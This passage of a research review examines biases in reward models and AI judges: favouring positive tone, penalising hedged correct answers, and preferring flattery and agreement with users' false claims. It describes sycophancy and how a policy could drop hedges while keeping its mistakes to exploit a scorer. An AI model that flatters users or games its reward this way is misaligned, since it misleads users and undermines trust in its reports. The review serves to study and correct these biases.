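For the "greatest thing" question, the search found "LOVE" with double asterisks on either side, the usual code for bold type. This version scored 9.05, while the bare word scored 4.56. In this model, the asterisks added about 4.5 points, much more than the 0.4-point difference between "LOVE" and "HOPE".

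The researchers also dropped the one-word limit and searched for longer answers to "What is the best thing ever?" The highest-scoring string (9.68) ended with "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" Many of the strings were ungrammatical, and emoji were common. When the question asked for the worst thing, the highest-scoring strings were about how subjective or debatable it was. The best of these scored 7.67, but scores for different questions can't be compared. Christian and colleagues suggest that the high scores for such answers may reflect a general avoidance of negative sentiment, even where negativity would be appropriate.

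A policy would rarely write such strings, especially if its training penalises it for departing from the starting model. The search also covered one small reward model, and the researchers did not formally test whether the question reverses the effect of sentiment in longer strings. To learn whether positive wording raises the scores of ordinary answers, a study has to change their tone.

### Positive tone in full responses

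*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a small reward model using Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had trained the 435-million-parameter model on HH-RLHF and three other datasets. GPT-4 Turbo marked every response for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness, eloquence and positive sentiment. A regression then estimated how many points each feature adds to the reward when the prompt and the other features stay the same.

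Revel and colleagues rank positive sentiment fifth among the features that contributed most to the score, after harmlessness, protecting privacy, helpfulness and eloquence. Harmlessness added 2.09 points and eloquence 0.81, while actual scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. Like any regression on existing text, this one can't rule out that cheerful responses were also better in ways the 19 features missed.

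Their second test comes closer to an experiment. They had another language model, Mistral 7B, rewrite a random 1% of the pairs, changing the style while keeping the meaning. They then kept only those pairs in which the labels for helpfulness and harmlessness stayed the same. Before the rewriting, the reward model agreed with the human choice on 74% of pairs, and afterwards on 71%. Of the features they examined, only shifts in sentiment significantly predicted which pairs went from agreement to disagreement. If the human-preferred response became less positive, the odds of this were 1.13 times as high. If the rejected response became more positive, they were 1.12 times as high. (The paper's sentence about the second figure has "chosen" where its notation refers to the rejected response.)

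These effects are small. If 10% of pairs would have switched anyway, multiplying the odds by 1.13 would raise that to just over 11%. The design also compares original responses with single rewrites, the weakness that RATE was built to avoid. Still, the effects are in the same direction as those Reber and colleagues found for positive sentiment with double rewrites. At least some reward models seem likely to have a modest preference for positive tone in full responses.

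### Exclamation marks, emoji and "Sure"

If reward models rewarded cheerfulness in general, they should also favour its typical cues. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested three of these cues: emoji, exclamation marks and affirmative openers. For each cue, they collected 200 responses that contained it and removed it without changing the rest of the text. The table gives the win rate, in per cent, of the version with the cue.

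| Scorer | Type | Emoji | Exclamation marks | Affirmative opener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | AI judge | 86.75 | 80.5 | 88.75 |
| Skywork-Critic | Language model trained to compare answers | 97.25 | 77.75 | 85 |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | Model trained to compare answers | 70.5 | 64.25 | 47.75 |
| ArmoRM | Reward model | 55 | 34.5 | 28.5 |
| FsfairX | Reward model | 15 | 28.5 | 59.5 |
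| OffsetBias-RM | Reward model | 28 | 38 | 30.5 |
| Zephyr-Beta | Score derived from a chat model's probabilities | 26.5 | 72 | 21 |

With 200 pairs, results within about seven points of 50% could be due to chance. Most of the other results are well beyond that range, but they differ in direction. GPT-4 Turbo strongly favoured exclamation marks, emoji and affirmative openers. All three conventional reward models scored responses lower for exclamation marks, and two also did so for emoji and affirmative openers.

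The ArmoRM row is the most informative because ArmoRM was also one of the ten models in the vocabulary test. In that test, its top answers to the "greatest thing" question were "LOVE", "Love" and "Happiness". Yet in full responses it preferred the version without exclamation marks about two times in three, and the version without the affirmative opener even more often. A reward model can evidently score happy words highly without favouring responses that sound enthusiastic.

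Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy tested a newer model, Skywork-V2-8B, on a broad mixture of prompts and found that it favoured only one of seven such features, bold type. They describe this as roughly consistent with the earlier results against exclamation marks and emoji. Yet the same model favoured coding answers that ended with "Hope this helps!" A reward model can therefore favour a cheerful phrase even if it generally doesn't favour the punctuation that goes with it.

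### What people vote for

Votes on Arena suggest that people do like a positive tone. Chen and colleagues found that very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. After they adjusted for length and formatting, positive tones still had positive coefficients and neutral ones had a negative coefficient. But very negative responses also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them as a joke, with prompts such as "Roast me". Like the reward models in the vocabulary test, these voters seem to judge whether the tone suits the request.

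Emoji had almost no effect on the votes, with a coefficient of −0.004. In an Arena dataset that Zhang and colleagues analysed, exclamation marks were slightly more common in preferred responses (18.5%) than in the others (15.8%). These are only correlations, but they give no sign that people dislike exclamation marks, so it is hard to explain the three reward models' low win rates as an accurate reflection of Arena users' preferences. GPT-4 Turbo's strong preference for emoji doesn't match the votes either.

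## Do reward models and AI judges penalise hedged answers?

Most scorers rate an answer lower when it contains a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", even if the answer is correct. They don't give a matching bonus for boosters such as "undoubtedly", and plain answers usually score highest. Some penalty is defensible, because a hedge gives the reader information. But several current reward models often rank a wrong answer stated plainly above a correct answer with a hedge.

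### An early test with unfinished answers

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, used an older open reward model from OpenAssistant to score responses to questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" Each response was only an opening such as "I think it's", with no city after it. The 30 openings were phrases that chatbots often produced. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, boosters (expressions of certainty) 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

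The model scored plain openings 3.2 points higher than boosters, which corresponds to a 96% preference for plain openings under the Bradley–Terry formula. It strongly penalised hedges, but it did not favour confident wording in general, since it would then have scored boosters at least as high as plain openings.

People treated the same kinds of openings differently. Zhou and colleagues showed them to 25 participants, who had to decide whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. Participants relied on the answer 89% of the time when it opened with a booster, 86% when the opening was plain and 10% when it was hedged, so they treated plain statements much like confident ones.

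Unfinished sentences are unusual input for a reward model, so these results don't show how much a hedge lowers the score of a complete answer. They also come from a single model that is now several years old.

Zhou and colleagues then searched the four preference datasets behind the model for the same kinds of wording. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). In direct comparisons, annotators preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than boosted ones. The researchers conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty rather than towards certainty.

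The labels support this only weakly. Texts with a hedge were rejected about 53% of the time, and texts with a booster about 52%. These are also counts from existing data, so the hedged texts may have been rejected for other reasons, such as being vaguer or not answering the question.

### AI judges with the correct answer in front of them

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, built a benchmark called EMBER to test whether an answer's tone affects a judge's verdict even when the judge can check the answer against a reference. They took the 20 hedges and 20 boosters that chatbots had used most in Zhou and colleagues' experiments and had GPT-4o add them to existing responses. Human annotators then checked that the results sounded natural.

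EMBER has two parts. The first contains 2,000 responses to factual questions. The judge sees the question, a reference answer and one response, and decides whether the response is correct. The second contains 823 pairs of responses, each pair answering one instruction, and the judge picks the correct response without a reference. The researchers ran each pair in both orders, because AI judges can favour a response for its place in the order.

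The table gives results for five judges. The first three columns of figures show how often each judge accepted correct factual answers written by GPT-4. The last two show how often it picked the correct response from a pair.

| AI judge | Plain | With booster | With hedge | Pair, both plain | Pair, only the correct one hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
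| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

Llama-3-8B accepted almost all the correct answers when they were plain, but fewer than half when they contained a hedge. Hedging also raised the share of wrong answers it rejected from 46.8% to 87.2%. Because the hedge made the model more likely to reject both right and wrong answers, the second change isn't a sign of better judgement.

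The 70-billion-parameter version lost only three points on the same task. Lee and colleagues find that larger models are generally more robust, but size doesn't explain everything. GPT-4o lost 19 points when given the reference answer, while the older GPT-4-turbo gained two. Llama-3-70B did well with a reference but lost 16.5 points when it had to choose between two answers.

When the correct response had a booster and the wrong one was plain, all five judges became 2 to 10 points less accurate. When both responses had a hedge, accuracy stayed within four points of its level for plain pairs. The judges could evidently still tell correct responses from wrong ones when both were hedged, but a hedge in only one response distorted the comparison.

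The penalty for hedging can be large enough to reverse a ranking. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's responses beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's responses cut its win rate to 22.8%.

But some of EMBER's hedges are much stronger than "perhaps". The second most common on Zhou and colleagues' list is "I cannot provide a definitive answer". One sample response in EMBER opens with that phrase and then names a television character and the actor who plays him. A judge could reasonably find this contradictory, so part of the measured penalty may be for incoherence.

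### Why EMBER's human judges ignored hedges

Lee and colleagues also gave 100 of the factual answers to nine people, with three assigned to each version of the wording. These people judged correctly 87.3% of the time for both plain answers and answers with boosters, and 87.0% of the time for answers with hedges. Yet in the datasets that Zhou and colleagues searched, hedged texts lost slightly more often than they won.

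The two groups had different tasks. EMBER's participants were given a reference answer and only had to say whether the response was correct, so the hedge was irrelevant. The preference datasets' annotators had to choose the better of two texts, so they could reasonably prefer the more direct one or treat a hedge as a clue that the writer was wrong. The hedges in those datasets also occurred naturally, so hedged texts may have been worse in other ways, whereas EMBER added hedges to finished answers. In any case, a test with 100 answers would probably miss a preference as small as 53 to 47.

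The human result is the right standard for the AI judges in the first part of EMBER, because the humans and the judges had the same reference answers and the same task. Reward models usually score without a reference answer, so they are closer to the annotators' position. A penalty that is plainly an error for a judge with the reference answer might be sensible for a reward model that has to work out the answer itself.

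### Five reward models and a required ordering

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, set out what a sensible penalty would look like. Let C be a correct answer and I an incorrect one, and let +U mark the version with a hedge. A reward model that is capable of the task should then satisfy

$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I)$$

Under the ordering, a reward model may deduct points for hedging a correct answer, but it must not score a plain wrong answer above a hedged wrong one, or any wrong answer above a correct one.

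They tested five reward models on four question sets covering school mathematics, general knowledge, academic subjects and mixed reasoning tasks. The plain version of each response introduced the answer with "The answer is", and the hedged version with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Three of the models are from the Skywork family, including Skywork-Llama-8B, which led RewardBench 2 at the time. The fourth is from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth is the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested.

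The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the correct answer contained a hedge and the wrong one didn't. The other two columns are simple averages of the published results for the four question sets.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost | Hedged correct beats plain wrong | Hedged wrong beats plain wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 28% | 5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 46% | 5% |
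| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 53% | 13% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 52% | 26% |
| OpenAssistant | 9.4 | 40% | 34% |

The average loss is 22.6 points. The OpenAssistant model lost the least, but only because it picked the correct answer about half the time even when both answers were plain, which is no better than guessing.

On school mathematics, every model scored the unhedged wrong answer above the hedged correct one in 53% to 75% of cases. The seven-word hedge therefore usually affected the score more than correctness did, even though answers in mathematics can be checked.

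The preference for plain wrong answers over hedged wrong ones was almost as general, appearing in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong options, where the hedged wrong answer won 63% of the time.

### Does a hedge deserve a lower score?

A defender of these reward models could say that a hedge is evidence that an answer is wrong. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine chatbots multiple-choice questions, answers with boosters were right 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32%. A grader who can't check an answer therefore has some reason to trust a hedged one less. A needless hedge also takes up the reader's time.

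The same study offers a way to put numbers on this. In a later version of their experiment, participants gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing if they looked it up. Suppose readers rely on an answer with probability $q$, and the answer is correct with probability $p$. Their expected score is then

$$q\,p - q\,(1-p) = q\,(2p-1)$$

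With the reliance rates above, $q$ is about 0.86 for plain wording and 0.10 for hedges. A correct answer is therefore worth 0.86 to the reader if it is plain and 0.10 if it is hedged, while a wrong answer is worth −0.10 if it is hedged and −0.86 if it is plain. Fein and colleagues require this same ordering.

The calculation supports part of the objection. Hedging a correct answer removes most of its value to the reader, so a large deduction can be fair. But the deduction should never make a correct answer score below a wrong one, and hedging a wrong answer should earn points because it stops people from relying on it. The size of these effects would change if looking things up took effort, or if a mistake lost more than one point.

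By the formula, plain wording is better for the reader if $p$ is above one half, and a hedge is better if $p$ is below it. A reward model that couldn't be sure of the answer, and used hedges as the objection suggests, would therefore score the plain version higher when the answer seems right and the hedged version higher when it seems wrong.

Fein and colleagues' results allow a test of this. They split the questions by whether the reward model ranked the plain correct answer above the plain wrong one, then compared the plain and hedged versions of the correct answer. The plain version should score higher where the model had ranked the answers correctly, and the hedged version should score higher on the remaining questions, because there the model had rated the correct answer as the worse one.

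The three Skywork models preferred the plain version 91% to 100% of the time in the first case, depending on the question set, and 79% to 100% of the time in the second. AllenAI-Llama-8B's preference for plain wording fell from 85% to 24% on PlausibleQA but stayed above 99% on school mathematics. At least for the Skywork models, the penalty depends far more on the wording than on how doubtful the answer is.

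The objection therefore justifies a deduction for hedging correct answers, but not the one these models apply. Accurate scoring doesn't require the penalty either, since Fein and colleagues removed most of it from the finished models with little effect on their general accuracy.

Using hedges as evidence of mistakes has another weakness if the score will train a policy. Hedges are informative because chatbots hedge more often when they are wrong. But a policy that loses points for hedging can drop the hedge and keep the mistake, leaving the grader without that evidence.

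The study's main limitation is that it tested only one hedge, attached to short replies to questions with known answers. A milder hedge, such as "probably", may be penalised less. The study also left out questions without a settled answer, such as when Homer was born, where penalising hedges would do more harm.

### Stated confidence

Some systems ask a model to rate its own confidence, which makes the cue easier to isolate. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) appended a randomly assigned rating, such as "Confidence: 2" or "Confidence: 9", to responses from RewardBench. Low ratings ran from 0 to 3 and high ones from 7 to 10. An instruction before the question asked for a rating from 0 to 10, so that the reward model would have a scale for the number.

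When two copies of the same response differed only in this rating, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher number, whether the response was good or bad. When the researchers gave the better response of a pair a low rating and the worse one a high rating, the models chose the worse response much more often than before. All the reward models tested showed the bias, though to different degrees. It was weaker without the instruction that explained the scale.

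One of their main test models, ArmoRM, usually preferred responses without exclamation marks or affirmative openers in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. A high confidence rating and an enthusiastic style are evidently separate cues, and a reward model can favour one while penalising the other.

When confidence is stated as a number, a scorer may favour particular digits. Fein and colleagues saw signs of this in some models, so they used the words "low", "medium" and "high" instead. They recorded which label each reward model preferred after the correct answer, and whether the model had picked that answer over the alternatives. A well-calibrated model would prefer "high" after correct answers it could identify and "low" after those it couldn't.

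They measured the match with a Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they have no consistent relation. It was 0.350 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.271 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, 0.182 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, 0.068 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and 0.001 for the OpenAssistant model. A model that rewarded "high" equally after every answer would show no relation, so the best of these models do adjust for correctness to some extent.

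Skywork-Llama-8B was the best calibrated of the five on confidence labels, yet it preferred unhedged sentences to hedged ones almost regardless of whether it had ranked the answers correctly. Its scores contain some information about when confidence is warranted, but the penalty for "I'm not entirely sure" seems to outweigh it.

### AI reviewers in 2026

Newer judges than EMBER's also mark hedged text down, at least when they review research papers. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) collected 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in a more confident and a less confident style, with instructions to leave the scientific content alone. Six AI models then reviewed the versions separately and rated them from 1 to 10.

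| AI reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Average scores (confident, hedged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6, 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6, 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7, 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 7.2, 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.0, 7.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1, 5.3 |

Many papers got the same score for their confident and hedged versions, and the average differences are small for the three proprietary models at the top of the table, but these differences can still change decisions. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the confident version of 21.0% of the papers and only the hedged version of 2.8%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 5.6% and 1.0%.

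The confident versions had fewer hedges and more boosters, so the researchers edited the two separately and retested the three proprietary models. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered all three models' scores. Removing boosters had a smaller effect, which was statistically significant only for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and adding boosters to the hedged versions didn't reliably help. As in Zhou and colleagues' test, the penalty for hedges is much clearer than any reward for boosters.

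The main comparison is between two rewrites by the same model, so most of the rewriter's own style should cancel out, much as it does in RATE. But the hedged versions were heavily hedged, with 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, about nine times the rate in the original papers.

The hedges also sometimes changed the meaning. In one sample, "evaluate" became "attempt to assess", which leaves open whether the researchers succeeded in assessing the two properties. A careful human reviewer might mark that down too.

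Papers have no answer key, so Fein and colleagues' ordering can't be applied directly, but the conference's decisions to accept or reject them are a rough substitute. If the AI reviewers rewarded appropriate doubt, hedging should hurt weaker papers less, or even help them. Five of the six reviewers significantly preferred the confident versions of both accepted and rejected papers. The sixth, Gemini 3.5 Flash, showed no significant preference among the rejected papers. The test is loose because conferences also reject papers whose claims are sound but unexciting.

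Some correlations in *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of subjectivity in AI judges, suggest that judges favour hedged answers rather than penalise them. Qualification is a positive predictor of which answer wins, with an accuracy of 64.6%, almost the same as assertiveness (64.9%). Acknowledging limitations is also a positive predictor, at 58.5%. But depth, breadth and elaboration all have an accuracy of 64.7%, so a single preference for fuller answers could explain much of the pattern.

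A qualification that limits a claim by adding a fact, such as "This works unless the file is open in another program", is more useful than a hedge that only casts doubt on it, such as "I'm not sure, but this works". AI judges may well reward the first kind and penalise the second. Adding each kind to copies of the same answer would test this, as long as the comparison accounted for the value of the extra fact.

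## Do reward models and AI judges reward flattery?

Reward models often score a wrong answer above a correct one if the user has suggested the wrong one. It is much less certain whether they also reward compliments, because most studies of flattery measure agreement with the user, either alone or mixed with praise. AI judges choose flattering answers more often than people do, but the main test of this also doesn't separate praise from agreement.

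### Praise and agreement

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because of sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of sycophancy. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated praise of the user. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim even though it answers correctly when asked a neutral question. In one example, a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks what the model thinks. The table extends this example to all four combinations of praise and agreement.

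| | Without praise | With praise |
|---|---|---|
| **Corrects the user** | I think 18 − 12 = 6. | You are brilliant. I think 18 − 12 = 6. |
| **Agrees with the user** | I think 18 − 12 = 5. | You are brilliant. I think 18 − 12 = 5. |

The two answers in each row differ only in whether they include a compliment, which is a lexical cue, while the two in each column differ in whether they are right. If a reward model scored "You are brilliant. I think 18 − 12 = 5" above the correct answer without a compliment, the compliment, the agreement or both could explain the higher score.

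Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether chat models represent the two behaviours separately. For each behaviour, they averaged the internal states of Qwen3-30B over responses with it and over responses without it, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space that tracks the behaviour. They also computed a direction for genuine agreement, which means repeating a user's claim when it is true.

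They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers (0.99) but nearly unrelated by layer 25 (0.07). The praise direction's similarity to each of them stayed below 0.2 in every layer. They then added one direction at a time to the model's internal state as it answered. Adding the praise direction made the model praise users more but hardly changed how often it agreed with them. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement made it repeat more false claims, with little effect on praise. Two smaller models gave similar results.

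The researchers varied the adjectives and sentence structures so that the praise direction wouldn't just track a few words, and included neutral phrases that resemble compliments, such as "perfectly adequate". But they inserted the praise themselves, didn't distinguish deserved from undeserved praise, and studied chat models rather than scorers, though developers usually build reward models from chat models. A reward model could plausibly favour either agreement or praise without the other, so a test of agreement is a poor substitute for a test of praise.

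### Most praise is for the user's work

A word list can easily catch "You are brilliant", but most chatbot praise is harder to spot. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, distinguish praise for the person, for the process ("You thought through this carefully") and for the outcome ("That's a strong argument"). Outcome praise was the most common type in all four models they tested, both overall and among excessive praise. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called a shallow moral argument "a strong, nuanced answer that most people would not arrive at naturally". Honest feedback also uses words like "strong" and "nuanced", so including them in a word list would flag a lot of deserved praise, while leaving them out would miss much of the undeserved praise.

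Whether praise is excessive also depends on who receives it. "Great work!" suits a five-year-old who has solved a simple sum, but not an engineer. The 2026 study therefore compares the praise in a response with the amount that the situation warrants:

$$\text{excess} = \max(0,\; P - W), \qquad W = \alpha\,\sigma\big(\beta_0 + \beta_1 (V - E)\big)$$

Here $P$ is the total strength of the praise, summed over sentences. $V$ is the quality of the user's contribution, from 0 to 1, and $E$ is the quality expected from that user. The S-shaped function $\sigma$ keeps the warranted praise $W$ between 0 and $\alpha$. The researchers fitted the constants to human judgements, separately for person, process and outcome praise.

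Models' praise depended only weakly on how much was warranted. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted GPT-5.4's responses into ten groups by warranted praise. Average warranted praise rose from 0.04 in the lowest group to 8.12 in the highest, while actual praise ranged only from 0.43 to 1.87. Excessive praise was concentrated in subjective areas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it in 41.9% of responses on moral reasoning and 0.3% on chemistry.

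These figures describe chatbots and don't show that a scorer caused the praise. But they suggest that a test of scorers should include subjective questions, because excessive praise is rare in answers about chemistry or mathematics.

The study also tested whether an AI judge can recognise excessive praise. It measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen excessive response gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. GPT-5.4, which saw the whole conversation, scored 0.700. A simple total of the praise in the response, ignoring how much was warranted, scored 0.851, and the full formula scored 0.919.

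The researchers had supplied the human labels themselves, so they also asked two experienced schoolteachers who didn't know the method to provide labels. Against the teachers' labels, the figures were 0.699, 0.758 and 0.843.

The simple total relies on a language model to label each sentence. Language models can evidently recognise praise in individual sentences, so the weakness seems to be in the judge's overall verdict. A judge that misses excessive praise is unlikely to deduct points for it reliably, although this test didn't measure which answers the judge preferred.

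Wording is also hard to separate from content in outcome praise. If a user asks for feedback on an essay, "That's a strong argument" is part of the answer and can be true or false. A compliment on the user's question is closer to a pure lexical cue, because deleting it usually removes no useful information.

### An early study of preference labels

Much of the concern that human feedback rewards sycophancy goes back to Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features. It decided, for example, which response was more truthful, which was more polite and which agreed better with the user's stated beliefs. Each feature was then coded as +1 if response A had more of it, −1 if response B did and 0 if they were equal. A logistic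 regression used these codes to predict the human choice:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the code for feature $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum of features in place of the difference in scores. The regression was Bayesian, so it started from the assumption that every weight was probably close to zero, updated that assumption using the data, and produced a range of plausible values for each weight.

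The regression predicted 71.3% of the choices in pairs it had not seen. A 52-billion-parameter preference model (another name for a reward model) trained on the same data predicted about 72%. A single feature changed a response's probability of being preferred by up to about 6 percentage points. A rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a difference of about 0.24 points in a reward model's score. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, although authoritativeness was sometimes stronger. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

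The features included politeness, friendliness and empathy but not praise, so the regression can't show whether annotators liked compliments. It also doesn't separate warranted from unwarranted agreement.

Sharma and colleagues then tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which the user states one and asks for a comment. The preference model scored a response that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that also explained the mistake above the agreeing response, but on the hardest of eight difficulty levels it favored the agreeing response 45% of the time.

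The 95% figure is weaker evidence of a preference for flattery than it seems, because the comparison mixes agreement with detail and persuasiveness. Humans wrote the corrections, which gave no further detail, while another preference model chose each agreeing response as the best of 4,096 attempts.

The explained corrections are a fairer comparison, but the 45% comes from the hardest misconceptions, where the preference model may have lacked the knowledge to tell which response was right. These were the misconceptions that Claude 2 itself rated most likely to be true, such as the claim that Georgia produces the most peaches in the US. People who couldn't look anything up also chose the truthful response less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

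Optimising against this preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem and to give kinder feedback on texts the user claimed to like. The feedback measure is the study's closest to flattery. But best-of-n selection with the same preference model made repeating the user's mistake less common.

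### When the reward model gets the answer right on its own

To account for gaps in a reward model's knowledge, Fein and colleagues counted only the questions for which the model scored the correct answer highest when the user suggested nothing. They then added a suggested answer, either wrong or correct, to the user's message and scored the candidate answers again. They used the same five reward models and four question sets as in their test of hedges.

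| Reward model | Picks the user's wrong answer | Picks the user's correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| OpenAssistant | 63.3% | 60.2% |

Ideally, the first column of figures would be 0% and the second 100%. AllenAI-Llama-8B's choices depended on what the user believed. It almost always kept the correct answer when the user suggested it, but switched to the user's wrong answer more than half the time.

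The OpenAssistant result is harder to interpret. The model had originally picked the correct answer to all of these questions, but it did so only 60.2% of the time after the user suggested that answer. Pressure to agree can't explain this drop. The model was close to guessing in the test of hedges, so many of its original correct answers were probably lucky, and any change to the prompt could have altered them. Its 63.3% therefore measures instability as well as agreement.

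The same check makes the results for the better models more convincing. When the suggestion was correct, Skywork-Qwen-8B moved away from the correct answer only 4.1% of the time, far less often than it adopted a wrong suggestion.

Some switching could be reasonable. The filter records which answer scored highest but not by how much, so it may include cases where the reward model barely favoured the correct answer. If users who suggest an answer are usually right, the suggestion is good evidence and should sometimes change the ranking in those cases. This argument is weaker for school mathematics, where the grader can check the answer.

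Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by deleting a single internal direction associated with agreement, but this could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. Sycophantic and genuine agreement may be harder to separate in the final layer of reward models, which they studied, than in the chat models where the two were found to have separate directions. Even in the chat models, those directions moved somewhat closer together again from layer 30 onwards.

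The researchers changed the user's message and left flattering words out of the candidate answers, so the results apply only to agreement, not to compliments.

### Do annotators prefer agreement?

Reward models could learn to favour the user's side if their training labels do. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for a preference for agreement in three datasets: HH-RLHF, whose labels come from paid workers; Arena votes; and Community Alignment, in which annotators from five countries choose among four responses. The researchers split each set of four responses into pairs.

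An AI grader rated each response from 0 (strong challenge to the user's claim) to 6 (explicit validation). It also assessed whether the claim was valid, because agreeing with a true claim is not a fault. The grader matched the human majority on 92% of 299 test examples. The table gives the percentage of pairs whose responses differed in each respect, and the rest were ties.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Preferred response less agreeable | Only the preferred response agrees inappropriately | Only the other response agrees inappropriately |
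|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 6.6% | 6.5% |

The preferred response was more often the more agreeable one, but by only about 11 points in HH-RLHF, 9 in Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In many cases the agreement was warranted. When the user made a valid factual claim, the margin was over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Arena.

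For invalid claims, the results differ in direction across datasets. When the claim was about morality or other people, the margin was 23.4 points in Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the labels favour agreement in some contexts but do not reward flattery in general.

That conclusion seems right, although the margins for inappropriate agreement are small partly because the two responses rarely differ in this respect. Among the pairs that do differ, annotators chose the inappropriately agreeable response 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. The HH-RLHF figure is just below the 59% for agreeableness in general, so annotators' weak preference for agreement in that dataset persists even when the user is wrong.

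The study didn't train reward models on these labels, so it doesn't show what a reward model would learn from them. A model could learn a general preference for agreement from cases where agreement was warranted, then apply it to false claims. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses mathematical analysis to identify a form of annotator bias that predicts when a learned reward will favour agreement over correctness.

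Like the other studies of agreement, this one measures content more than vocabulary. In one of its examples, a user asks how vaccines cause autism. The sycophantic reply contains no compliment or explicit "yes", but it accommodates the user by describing settled science as "complex and still debated".

### Tests of flattering words

Very little of the evidence isolates flattering words. Bharadwaj and colleagues come closest to a general test, but their answer pairs mix praise with agreement. They used 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" They then had GPT-4o make each answer "more agreeable with the user", for example by validating the user's perspective or mirroring their language. GPT-4o could do this by complimenting the user, agreeing that modern art is lazy, or both. AI judges preferred the agreeable version 75%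 to 85% of the time, but this doesn't show how much the compliments contributed.

The human figure of about 50% may mean that the annotators were mostly indifferent to flattery or disagreed with each other about the same answers. It probably doesn't mean that they consistently liked flattery in half of the answers and disliked it in the other half, because they agreed about as often as they would have by chance. The study's agreement rate counts a unanimous vote of three as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%. The sycophancy pairs averaged 74%, and three people voting at random would average 75%.

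For the same reason, it is hard to say whether the reward models were right about individual pairs. They chose the agreeable version slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of pairs. Much of that disagreement could be noise in the human votes. The AI judges' strong preference for agreeable answers is harder to dismiss as noise, because random votes would not produce it.

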